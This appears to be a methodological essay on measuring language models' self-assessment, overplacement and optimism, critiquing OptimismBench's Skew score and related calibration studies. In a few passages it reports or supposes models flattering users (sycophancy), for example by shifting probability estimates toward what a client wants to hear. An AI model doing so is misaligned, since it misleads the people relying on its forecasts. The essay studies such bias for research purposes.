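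Malberg and colleagues also tested a respondent that answered at random. It averaged about zero over the whole benchmark, which they took as a sign that their metric is unbiased. But a random respondent has no information about itself. A better baseline is a respondent that is not optimistic but takes into account that it is a program. That respondent would score 1.00 on every impossible misfortune.

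The same benchmark's test for the illusion of control has a similar weakness. In the prompt, an organisation has hired the model to supervise an activity that typically succeeds half the time, and the test counts any estimate above 50% as bias. Some versions also describe the model as highly familiar with the activity, which would be a fair reason to expect better than typical results.

### Which human artifacts carry over

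The comparison method needs a whole population, so that its members' differences from the average cancel out. Tests of language models usually involve only a few models, which are rarely the whole group they compare themselves with. Five leading models could all correctly rate themselves above the average language model, since that average includes many small and old models. Asking one model 1,000 questions doesn't create a population either, because all the answers are about the same model.

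Minority undersampling mostly does not apply here, because it depends on random sampling and researchers choose models by hand. Scale attenuation would return if someone asked a group of models to rate themselves from −3 to +3 and averaged the results. A percentage scale has room for extreme answers, and its distortion comes from rounding and from the division used to calculate the score.

Base-rate regression is the artifact that carries over best to language models. It requires only that a model combine a mistaken estimate for other models with more specific information about itself. The effect can accumulate over many questions put to a single model.

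All three mechanisms also depend on respondents knowing something that sets them apart from the average, such as their family history. The equivalent for a language model is much less obvious, and how to interpret any comparison the model makes depends on what that equivalent is.

### Better information about oneself

Moore and Healy's theory of differential regression describes what happens when people know a little about their own performance and less about everyone else's. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a ten-question quiz before seeing the questions. The quiz is hard, and she scores 3, which is also the average for everyone else. She doesn't know her score yet, but she has a gut feeling about it that is noisy but right on average.

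A sensible person estimates her score by combining her noisy feeling about how she did with what she expected beforehand. If she gives her expectation a weight of 0.4, her estimate of her own score averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. Her evidence about other people is weaker, because her own difficulties might mean that the quiz is hard or just that she did badly. So she relies more on her expectation when she estimates someone else's score. With a weight of 0.8, that estimate averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6.

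The weights depend on three variances: her uncertainty about the quiz's difficulty (D), the spread of skill and luck between people (T), and the noise in her gut feeling (N). Her expectation gets a weight of N / (D + T + N) in the estimate for herself and (T + N) / (D + T + N) in the estimate for someone else. If T and N are each twice as large as D, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8. (Moore and Healy print T + N in the formula for a person's own score, but their assumptions give N alone. For someone else's score they print T / (D + T), which applies once she knows her own result.)

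| Quiz | Actual score, self and others | Estimate for self | Estimate for others | Overestimation | Self minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Easy | 7 | 6.2 | 5.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

On the hard quiz, the quiz taker overestimates her score but underestimates how well she did compared with other people. On the easy quiz, she makes the opposite errors. A researcher could call her overconfident or underconfident, depending on whether he asked about her score or how she compared with others. Yet she has no bias for or against herself and has made the best use of what she knew.

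Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 quizzes. Average scores were 8.86 on the easy quizzes and 0.71 on the hard ones. Before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own scores at 8.64 and 1.50, slightly too low on the easy quizzes and too high on the hard ones. As the theory predicts, they mistakenly believed they had scored higher than others on the easy quizzes and lower on the hard ones.

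Two details of the method matter for anyone who wants to repeat it with models. The students estimated the score of one randomly selected earlier participant instead of "the average student", because an average varies much less than an individual score and the theory is about individuals. And the measure of overplacement subtracts the real difference:

overplacement = (estimate for self − estimate for other) − (own score − other's score).

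A student who thinks she won by two points and did win by two points gets a zero.

### Confidence in character

Xu and colleagues adapted this experiment for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, using science questions from high-school to expert level in sets of ten. The models estimated how many questions in a set they could answer, without answering them in the same prompt. To get an estimate for "others", Xu and colleagues told each model to adopt the persona of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, answer the questions and estimate its score in that role.

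All three models gave higher estimates when answering as experts and lower ones when answering as laymen, though their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also gave low estimates when answering as a randomly chosen person, while Claude 3's estimates were close to neutral.

Xu and colleagues subtract the model's overconfidence as itself from its overconfidence in the role. This reverses the sign of Moore and Healy's formula, so the labels are reversed too. Suppose a model predicts 6 out of 10 as itself and scores 6, then predicts 3 as a layman and again scores 6. Xu and colleagues would record −3 and call it underplacement. Moore and Healy's formula gives +3, which is overplacement, because the model predicted too low a score for the layman.

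I would be wrong to read either number as a judgment about laymen, though, and so would anyone else.

The score of 6 reflects the model's own ability, because it kept answering as well as it could while playing a layman. A real layman might well get 3 out of 10 on college physics, in which case the estimate of 3 would be right. The experiment shows that a short instruction can change a model's stated confidence a lot without changing its performance. It cannot show how a model ranks itself against people, because no people took the quiz.

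### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Differential regression assumes that respondents know more about themselves than about others. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, checked whether this holds for language models. They tested 20 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. Each model attempted 421 to 1,000 questions per benchmark and, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it could answer each one (yes or no).

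Moran and Whiting first looked at how different models' yes-or-no judgments are related. Two models can rank questions identically by difficulty and still give different answers, because one has a higher threshold for answering yes. Whenever they disagree, the model with the lower threshold is the one that answers yes. Moran and Whiting used the tetrachoric correlation, which is designed for this situation and treats each answer as the result of a hidden continuous signal that either passes a threshold or doesn't.

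On the factual questions, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these hidden signals. The models largely agreed on which questions were harder but differed in where they put the threshold. Each model's threshold was fairly consistent across benchmarks, and the Gemini models' thresholds were the most overconfident. The mathematics and programming results violated the statistic's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat that part of the analysis as exploratory.

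The shared scale was only a rough guide to real difficulty. On the factual benchmark, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale built from the models' actual results. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions that nearly all models got right, nearly all got wrong, or nearly all judged the same way. Some drop is expected because narrowing the range of difficulty lowers a correlation by itself.

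The more direct test of self-knowledge is what they call pairwise calibration. For two models, A and B, it measures whether the one that is more confident about a question also does better on it. With c for confidence and p for performance, the logic is easiest to see in terms of covariance:

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B) − cov(c_A, p_B) − cov(c_B, p_A).

The first two terms on the right measure how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, and the last two measure how well it tracks the other model's. Suppose the first two are 0.05 each. If the last two are zero, the total is 0.10. If they are also 0.05 each, the total is zero even though each model's confidence is informative about its own results, because it is equally informative about the other model's.

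Moran and Whiting used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Averaged over pairs of models, it was 0.037 on the factual benchmark and 0.025 on one of the mathematics benchmarks, Omni-MATH. They compared these figures with two kinds of shuffled data:

- In one, they shuffled every model's judgments and results separately. This keeps the rates of yes answers and correct answers but destroys every other relationship, so tau should be about zero. The real values were slightly higher.
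- In the other, they kept each model's judgment attached to its own result but mixed up which question was which between models. This preserves each model's calibration and removes whatever the models share. Tau was then clearly higher than in the real data, on every benchmark except one.

The second comparison is more informative because the real data should have looked more like the shuffled data if each model's confidence drew on information about that particular model. Most of the small remaining signal came from pairs with unequal accuracy. A model that always fails and always answers "no" would make any partner's confidence look well directed. When Moran and Whiting limited the analysis to pairs with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

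The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where tau averaged 0.072 and held up between models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting split the models into those trained to reason at length before answering and those without such training. The signal was concentrated in pairs with one model of each kind, where the median tau was 0.129, and was not statistically significant between two models of the same kind. The transcripts suggested that this was because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and then reported how it had gone.

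Moran and Whiting don't count a forecast based on an attempt as self-knowledge, because they define self-knowledge as assessing an ability without using it. That definition is reasonable for their purpose, but a user who wants a reliable forecast may be happy with one made this way. The attempt does matter when a model compares itself with others, because it gives the model new evidence about itself but none about the other models, and that imbalance produces differential regression.

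They also tested whether a model's own judgments or the consensus of all the models better predicted that model's results. They asked one model per benchmark (two for factual recall) the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. The consensus was the better predictor in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on MATH, the consensus ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one 74% of the time, against 63% for GPT-4o's own judgments. Averaging over many models cancels noise, so the consensus had an advantage regardless of what any model knew about its abilities. Still, a model with much private knowledge of its own abilities should have done better.

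A model's apparent assessment of itself may therefore be mostly an estimate of how hard the question is for language models generally, combined with its own threshold. The model can still be overconfident, and a low threshold may be a real bias from training, but the error would not show that the model overrates itself relative to others.

Asking for a single yes or no weakens the result somewhat, because two models that would have said 95% and 60% look identical if both answer yes. Finer judgments might reveal differences that this method misses.

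### Evidence for private knowledge

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a similar conclusion by training models to predict success. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, trained on the same task, was right 78.2% of the time. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, which makes these two figures limited evidence. However, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and without training. When they included Llama's answers in the prompt, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, presumably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

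Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the numbers a model computes internally as it reads the question. For each of three small models, they compared a probe that used the model's own numbers with probes that used another model's.

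Over all questions, the model's own numbers gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicted one model's success would usually predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this group, the model's own numbers gave an advantage of about 5%, and an advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They found no such advantage in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a calculation from the question.

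The choice of questions probably exaggerates this advantage. If the other model's internal numbers reflect its own success, they give the wrong prediction on every question that only one of the two models answers correctly. But that could only happen if internal numbers carry information about a particular model's success, so the basic finding still holds.

Both results can be true, because a probe can find information inside a model that is missing from the model's self-report. Moran and Whiting found something similar in the text models write while judging their own ability. A crude classifier that counted features of this text, such as hedging words, and also used features of the question predicted success better than the models' own judgments on three of the six benchmarks.

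There is also some evidence that training can bring out self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own past behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could. The advantage was often limited to simple tasks, and it applied to predicting what a model would choose, not whether it would be correct.

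### Asking about a named model

A fairer test asks a model the same question about itself and about one other named model, then compares both estimates with what the models actually do. Suppose models A and B attempt the same questions, and A gets 60% right and B 65%. The table shows two pairs of estimates A might have given.

| A's estimate for itself | A's estimate for B | A's overestimation of itself | A's overplacement |
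|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | +20 points | (80 − 70) − (60 − 65) = +15 points |
| 80% | 85% | +20 points | (80 − 85) − (60 − 65) = 0 |

If A were asked only about itself, the result would be the same in both rows. Only the first row suggests that A favors itself. In the second, A overrates both models by the same amount, so it is misjudging either the questions or language models in general.

Even that row needs a check for differential regression. Having better information about oneself than about others is enough to produce overplacement on easy questions and underplacement on hard ones. The test should therefore include both kinds of question, because a tendency to favour oneself should push the comparison in the same direction on each, while differential regression reverses direction.

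Researchers can also reduce the imbalance in information by giving A a sample of both models' past results. This matters most when B is newer than A's training data, since A may then know only B's name. Xiao and colleagues found such records useful. In their study, a single model trained on the results of eight models predicted success better than separate models each trained on one model's results.

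Finally, B should make the same two estimates. If both models overrate A relative to B, the cause is more likely to be A's reputation in the training data than A favouring itself.

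## Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

A test of optimism can avoid comparing the model with anyone else by describing one situation and asking, in separate conversations, how likely a good outcome is and how likely that outcome is not to happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, and a different total can suggest a tilt toward good or bad news. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 language models this way and classed 14 of them as optimistic. Its scores reflect something real about the models, but the way they are calculated makes them a poor measure of optimism.

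### Sixty scenarios and one score

The main test has 60 short scenarios, ten each about academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics less familiar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In a separate conversation, it estimates the chance that the student does not pass. Cho and Koshiyama invented the scenarios, so there are no real outcomes to check the answers against.

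Their score, Skew, compares the stated chance of success with the chance implied by the answer about failure:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They asked each question five to ten times and averaged the results over the scenarios, counting a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) and +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

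Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven openly available models before and after the second stage of training. All five Qwen models fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and all four Llama models rose by 15.2 to 40.9. Gemma-2-2b changed the most, from −17.5 to +36.0. The Mistral model fell by 2.8, but only about a tenth of its answers from before this stage were readable.

When a scenario stated the base rate, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants, Skew was zero for every model. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models distort probabilities they have to estimate themselves, but not those the scenario states.

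### What the two answers add up to

The formula is easier to interpret without the brackets:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Skew is the amount by which the model's answers for the chance of success and the chance of failure add up to more than 100. A model scores as an optimist if it gives high numbers to everything and as a pessimist if it gives low ones.

Let *p* be the chance of success that an unbiased respondent would give. Let *o* be optimism, the number of points by which a model shifts its estimates toward the good outcome. Let *a* be yes-bias, the number of points it adds to whatever outcome the question mentions. Then

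P(success) = *p* + *o* + *a*

P(failure) = (100 − *p*) − *o* + *a*.

The two answers add up to 100 + 2*a* because optimism cancels out, so Skew equals 2*a*. The table applies the formulas to an event with a 60% chance of success.

| Respondent | *o* | *a* | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Very optimistic | +20 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Very pessimistic | −20 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
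| Yes-bias only | 0 | +5 | 65 | 45 | +10 |
| Very pessimistic, with yes-bias | −20 | +5 | 45 | 65 | +10 |

Tversky and Koehler's well-known psychological theory gives the same result. *Support theory* (1994), which Cho and Koshiyama cite as a precedent for paired questions, models the judged probability of a hypothesis as its share of the total support for it and its alternative. The judged probabilities of passing and failing therefore add up to 100%, however the support is divided. If the evidence gives passing 3 units of support and failing 2, the judgments are 60% and 40%. An optimist who counts the evidence for passing twice has 6 units against 2, answers 75% and 25%, and still gets a Skew of zero.

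Optimism might not move both answers equally. If it raises the estimate of success by *o*₁ and lowers the estimate of failure by *o*₂, Skew equals *o*₁ − *o*₂ + 2*a*, so optimism affects the score only through the difference between the two shifts. With no yes-bias, a model that raises its estimate of success by 10 points and lowers its estimate of failure by 4 scores +6. A model that raises success by 4 and lowers failure by 10 scores −6, and OptimismBench would class it as a pessimist, although its answers are just as hopeful overall.

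Cho and Koshiyama print one pair of answers from GPT-5.4, which gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Skew is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, and they describe the response as pessimistic. But suppose the student's real chance of passing is 60%. GPT-5.4's chance of success would then be 12 points too high and its chance of failure 20 points too low, so both answers would be too optimistic.

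In their opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This pair scores −15, lower than any of the 16 models' averages, though most people would find those numbers fairly encouraging for a startup. The missing 15% might not be an error, since some startups neither succeed nor fail outright.

### Fifty is not the right answer

Cho and Koshiyama also report the two answers separately, as distances from 50%. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the chance of success 6.6 points below 50% and the chance of failure 1.1 points below. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet is nearly accurate about risks but "underestimates opportunities". That would follow if the true chance of success in these scenarios averaged about 50%, but the true average is unknown. If it were 43%, Sonnet's estimates of success would be right on average and its estimates of failure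 would be about 8 points too low, so Sonnet would be optimistic.

The separate averages are still useful for comparing the models' optimism, because every model judged the same scenarios. Subtracting the failure answer from the success answer cancels the yes-bias and leaves 2*p* − 100 + 2*o*. Although *p* is unknown, it is the same for every model, so a larger difference means a more optimistic model. The table shows the differences for the six models whose separate averages Cho and Koshiyama published, from a pilot with five runs per question.

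| Model | Mean P(success) | Mean P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 both gave failure a higher average chance than success, and by a wider margin than Sonnet did, although OptimismBench classes them as optimists and Sonnet as a pessimist. Half the difference between a model's average chances of success and failure estimates its optimism, and the six models are within about 5 points of each other on this measure. Half of Skew estimates yes-bias, which varies by about 10 points across the models. These estimates assume that each model adds the same amount,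 *a*, to both answers, and the small differences in optimism could be noise.

### What the robustness checks can exclude

Cho and Koshiyama concede part of this, stating that Skew measures internal coherence rather than distance from any true value, and attributing GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation, not directional optimism". The same explanation seems to apply to GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash 3, which also averaged above 50 for both outcomes.

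They also concede that the sign depends on the task. In a pilot with seven models, they asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and how strongly its alternative, and six of the seven scored between −13 and −70. When the task was to weigh opportunities against risks, all seven scored between +16 and +42. (The paper describes this task as rating the significance of each, but the prompt it prints asks for the three most important factors and whether each favours a good or bad outcome.)

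But the scores in these pairs don't have to add up to 100. One pair covers approving a bike lane proposal in its current form and shelving it for further study, and a sensible adviser might recommend neither and suggest changes. Similarly, a new business can have both important opportunities and important risks. Since the sums have no correct value, calling the first set of scores cautious and the second optimistic overinterprets them.

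Skew is a stable property of a model. Its sign stayed the same when Cho and Koshiyama changed the length of the instructions or the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), and skew varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. The scores are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one prompt, but a stable yes-bias could produce the same results.

Two other checks were meant to help explain the cause. One varied whether the scenario was about "a person", "you" or "a close friend". This had an effect of less than two points, which Cho and Koshiyama took to rule out sycophancy. But if a model flattered the user by raising its estimated chance of success by 5 points and lowering its estimated chance of failure by 5 points, its Skew would not change.

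In the other check, they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, and they inferred that the bias has a deeper cause than the prompt. But a model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving Skew unchanged.

The zero offset for stated base rates also doesn't separate optimism from yes-bias. A model that reads "25%" can copy the number for admission and subtract it from 100 for rejection, without either bias affecting its answers. A more informative control would use pairs in which neither outcome is better, such as a visitor taking the left or the right staircase. If a model's answers to such pairs also added up to 110, a Skew of +10 would not be due to optimism.

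The before-and-after comparison is still a useful finding about coherence. Gemma-2-2b's answers for the chance of success and the chance of failure added up to 82.5 on average before the second stage of training and to 136 after it. Developers would want to know about a change that large, but it doesn't show that training made the model optimistic.

### The same formula with "yes" and "no"

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use a score of the same form and interpret it differently. As part of a study of sycophancy, they asked models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so they calculated

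β = P(yes, when asked if it is wrong) + P(yes, when asked if it is acceptable) − 1.

The paper interprets β as a preference for a word rather than a moral judgment, because "yes" to one question means the opposite of "yes" to the other. On the moral questions, β was within 6.6 percentage points of zero for every model before any user pressure.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates a model's stance from its response bias by asking the model whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it. The difference between the two "yes" rates estimates the stance, and their sum minus one estimates the response bias. Huang warns against grouping the answers the wrong way round, because the stance would then be mistaken for bias. OptimismBench makes the reverse mistake and treats a response bias as a stance.

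Huang also found that response bias has several components. On a scale where the largest possible bias is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, but when the options were labelled A and B, it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. A question that asks for a percentage doesn't contain the word "yes", so any yes-bias in OptimismBench is probably closer to this tendency to affirm than to a preference for a word.

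Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it, using questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Braun asked each question in a neutral form with two options and in several yes/no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun found no acquiescence and concluded that, in English, models lean toward answering "no" whether that signals agreement or disagreement.

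The published counts don't support the part about disagreement. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which was the first option in the neutral question, but Braun compared the number of these answers with how often the models had chosen the second option. Huang and Zhang's formula doesn't need the neutral question. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 38% of the English "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, which together exceed 100% by 30 points. The excess is between 20 and 28 points for three of the other models and −2 for GPT-4o.

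Four of the five models leaned toward "yes" overall, although trouble with negation may explain some of that. Calling them agreeable would also be wrong, because answering "yes" to the second question is a way of disagreeing.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly inclined to answer "yes" and others "no". Some models could therefore have positive Skews and others negative ones even if none is optimistic or pessimistic.

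### Forecasts of events with known outcomes

If researchers know the actual success rate, they can calculate the error in each answer. Half the difference between the errors is *o*, and half their sum is *a*. Suppose 60 of 100 projects succeed, and a model's average estimates are 72% for success and 34% for failure. The errors are +12 and −6 percentage points, so *o* is 9 and *a* is 3. Skew would be +6 whatever the value of *o*.

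Most forecasting studies ask only one of the two questions, so their errors contain *o* + *a*. Even so, they don't show a general tilt toward good outcomes. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models to forecast whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The models' mean forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, but 75.4% of the trials were completed. If completion is the good outcome, the models were 4 to 10 percentage points too pessimistic, and even more pessimistic than that if they had a positive yes-bias.

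This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had learned about many of the trials in training. Given only a description of the design, they supplied the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. The prompts also included final enrolment figures, which are low for trials that stopped early. When the true rate is 75%, noise that pulls forecasts toward 50% will also lower their average, even without any pessimism.

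*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) also found an error in the pessimistic direction. GPT-5.6-Sol estimated the survival of cancer patients from their clinical details. Its estimates were fairly close for the first few years but increasingly too low at longer horizons, for nearly all cancer types and in both groups of patients. One group's records were private, so the model could not have memorised them. Older survival statistics in the training data might explain the error just as well as pessimism.

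Some of the evidence for optimism comes from finance. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts of stock returns were too high compared with both past and later returns. A forecast of a return doesn't affirm or deny anything, so yes-bias is an unlikely cause. But according to a Princeton summary of a talk by Green, the models were also too pessimistic about the 90th percentile, the return a stock should beat only one time in ten. Optimism alone would have raised that estimate too.

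Recommendations to buy are harder to interpret than forecasts. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large, mostly technology stocks. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" about 96% of the time, even after the market had fallen. However, a forecaster who gives every stock a 55% chance of rising should say "buy" every time if the only alternative is "sell". The unanimous calls were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose overall.

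Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, weakened an internal feature associated with positive sentiment in a small model, Gemma-2-9B, while it classified company news as positive or negative. The model made fewer positive classifications, and larger gains followed those that remained. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a portfolio based on the classifications rose from 4.24 to 4.51. This suggests that some of the original positive classifications were unwarranted, but a stricter threshold for positive classifications might improve their average quality even in an unbiased model.

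Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, come closer to isolating *o*. They found that GPT-4 made overly optimistic forecasts about individual people and that the bias shrank when they presented the same data as a task about non-human outcomes. A yes-bias should be about the same in both versions, so it can't easily explain the difference. They think GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from qualitative details was part of the cause. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

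Comparing forecasts with known outcomes can also mislead if researchers group events by how they turned out. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes asking models about 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and predicts that they will give high chances of success to trials that failed. An unbiased forecaster would do the same. If 70% of trials succeed and nothing distinguishes the successful ones in advance, the correct forecast is 70% for every trial, including those that later fail. A test for optimism therefore has to compare forecasts with outcomes across all the trials.

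A test of optimism also has to record which outcomes are good. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. That result is evidence about confidence, not optimism, unless welcome events are separated from unwelcome ones.

### One event that is good for one party and bad for another

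Researchers can estimate optimism without knowing *p* if they choose an event that benefits one party at another's expense. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to play a match. One prompt describes the match, tells the model to act as Alice's adviser and asks for the chance that Alice wins. A second prompt is identical except that the model advises Bob, and it still asks for the chance that *Alice* wins. The two answers are

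*p* + *o* + *a* and *p* − *o* + *a*.

The difference between the two answers is 2*o*. Answers of 69% and 59% would mean 5 points of optimism for the model's own side, regardless of Alice's real chance or the yes-bias. Simmons and Massey's football study used a similar idea, comparing supporters with neutral fans.

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied events of the right kind but for a different purpose. They asked models about 65 prediction markets on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would capture or control a particular place by a given date. The forecasts averaged 2.0 points above later market prices when the models saw only the market's description and price, and 3.4 points above when the models also saw English-language news and other material. Khandoga and colleagues attribute the increase to one-sided framing in the English-language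 material and to the absence of Ukrainian sources. In their written reasoning, the models used 2.3 to 3.7 times as many offensive verbs, such as "capture" and "advance", for Russia as for Ukraine.

A forecast that is too favourable to Russia is optimistic for one side and pessimistic for the other, so neither word describes the error. Yes-bias could have contributed, because the questions asked whether a capture *would* happen, and only 3 of the 65 markets resolved yes. Khandoga and colleagues also tried an inverted question, whether Russia would *fail* to capture the place. They report the direction of the contradictions but not the sum of the two probabilities, which would have given an estimate of *a*.

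To estimate *o* from the same markets, a researcher would keep the question and the articles fixed and change only which country the model is advising. The answers could still differ because the model was telling the client what the client wanted to hear. Telling the model that the client will never see the forecast would reduce that problem.

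## Noisy confidence and the difficulty of the questions

How overconfident a model looks when it rates its own answers depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. The same respondent can therefore look overconfident on a hard benchmark and underconfident on an easier one, even if the only cause is random error in the stated confidence.

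### Noise without bias

Suppose a respondent answers 1,000 questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each of 500 questions and a 90% chance on each of the other 500. It has no bias in its own favour, but when it reports its chance of being right, it gives the correct value only 80% of the time and the other value 20% of the time.

| Questions | Reports 60% | Reports 90% | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
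|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard | 400 (240 right) | 100 (60 right) | 66% | 60% | +6 points |
| 500 easy | 100 (90 right) | 400 (360 right) | 84% | 90% | −6 points |
| All 1,000 | 500 (330 right) | 500 (420 right) | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The respondent looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even though its mean confidence equals its accuracy. The mistakes don't cancel within a row because a respondent that misreads a hard question can only rate its chances too high, and one that misreads an easy question can only rate them too low. This is a case of regression toward the mean, the tendency of noisy measurements to be less extreme on average than the values they track.

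Reading the same table by column gives a different result. Of the answers with 90% confidence, 84% are right, which looks like overconfidence. Of those with 60% confidence, 66% are right, which looks like underconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this to explain a contradiction in psychology. Researchers who sorted judgments by true probability had generally found people too cautious, while those who sorted them by stated confidence had found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, then reproduced both with a model in which random error disturbs people's underlying judgments.

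A respondent that knew how often it misread a question could also allow for this noise, stating 66% instead of 60% and 84% instead of 90%. It would then be perfectly calibrated, but its hard-easy effect would be larger. The table compares it with other invented respondents on the same 1,000 questions.

| Respondent | Gap on hard questions | Gap on easy questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each chance exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
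| Noisy, as above | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Noisy, but allows for it | +9.6 | −9.6 | 0 |
| States 75% every time | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| Noisy, and adds 10 points to every report | +16 | +4 | +10 |

Only the last respondent is biased toward its own answers, and this bias shows in the average gap. The difference in the gap between hard and easy questions, which I'll call the tilt, mostly reflects how well a respondent can tell them apart.

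### Sorting questions by the results of the same test

Researchers rarely know the true chance of a right answer, so they usually call a set of questions hard if respondents got many of them wrong. Bad luck can then make a set look hard and the respondents look overconfident, even when their confidence contains no noise. Good luck does the opposite. Suppose someone takes many ten-question quizzes, has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 75% confidence. If by luck she gets six right on one quiz and nine on another, she looks overconfident by 15 points on the "hard" quiz and underconfident by 15 on the "easy" one, although the two were equally hard.

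Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. If *d* is the share of correct answers on a test and *f* is the mean confidence, then

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*).

A negative result means overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. This happens whenever confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each one-point rise in accuracy. Merkle found that almost any realistic respondent meets this condition, including one whose confidence is perfectly calibrated on each question and one whose confidence is unrelated to the questions. If the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, his model predicts the effect as long as the variance of the noise is below 0.167. Estimates of that variance from human data are between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle concluded that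 finding the effect doesn't help distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, measured how much of the human effect remains after correction. They studied general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, where confidence runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The ends of the scale add to the problem, because error can only lower the confidence reported by a person who is certain and raise that reported by a person who is guessing.

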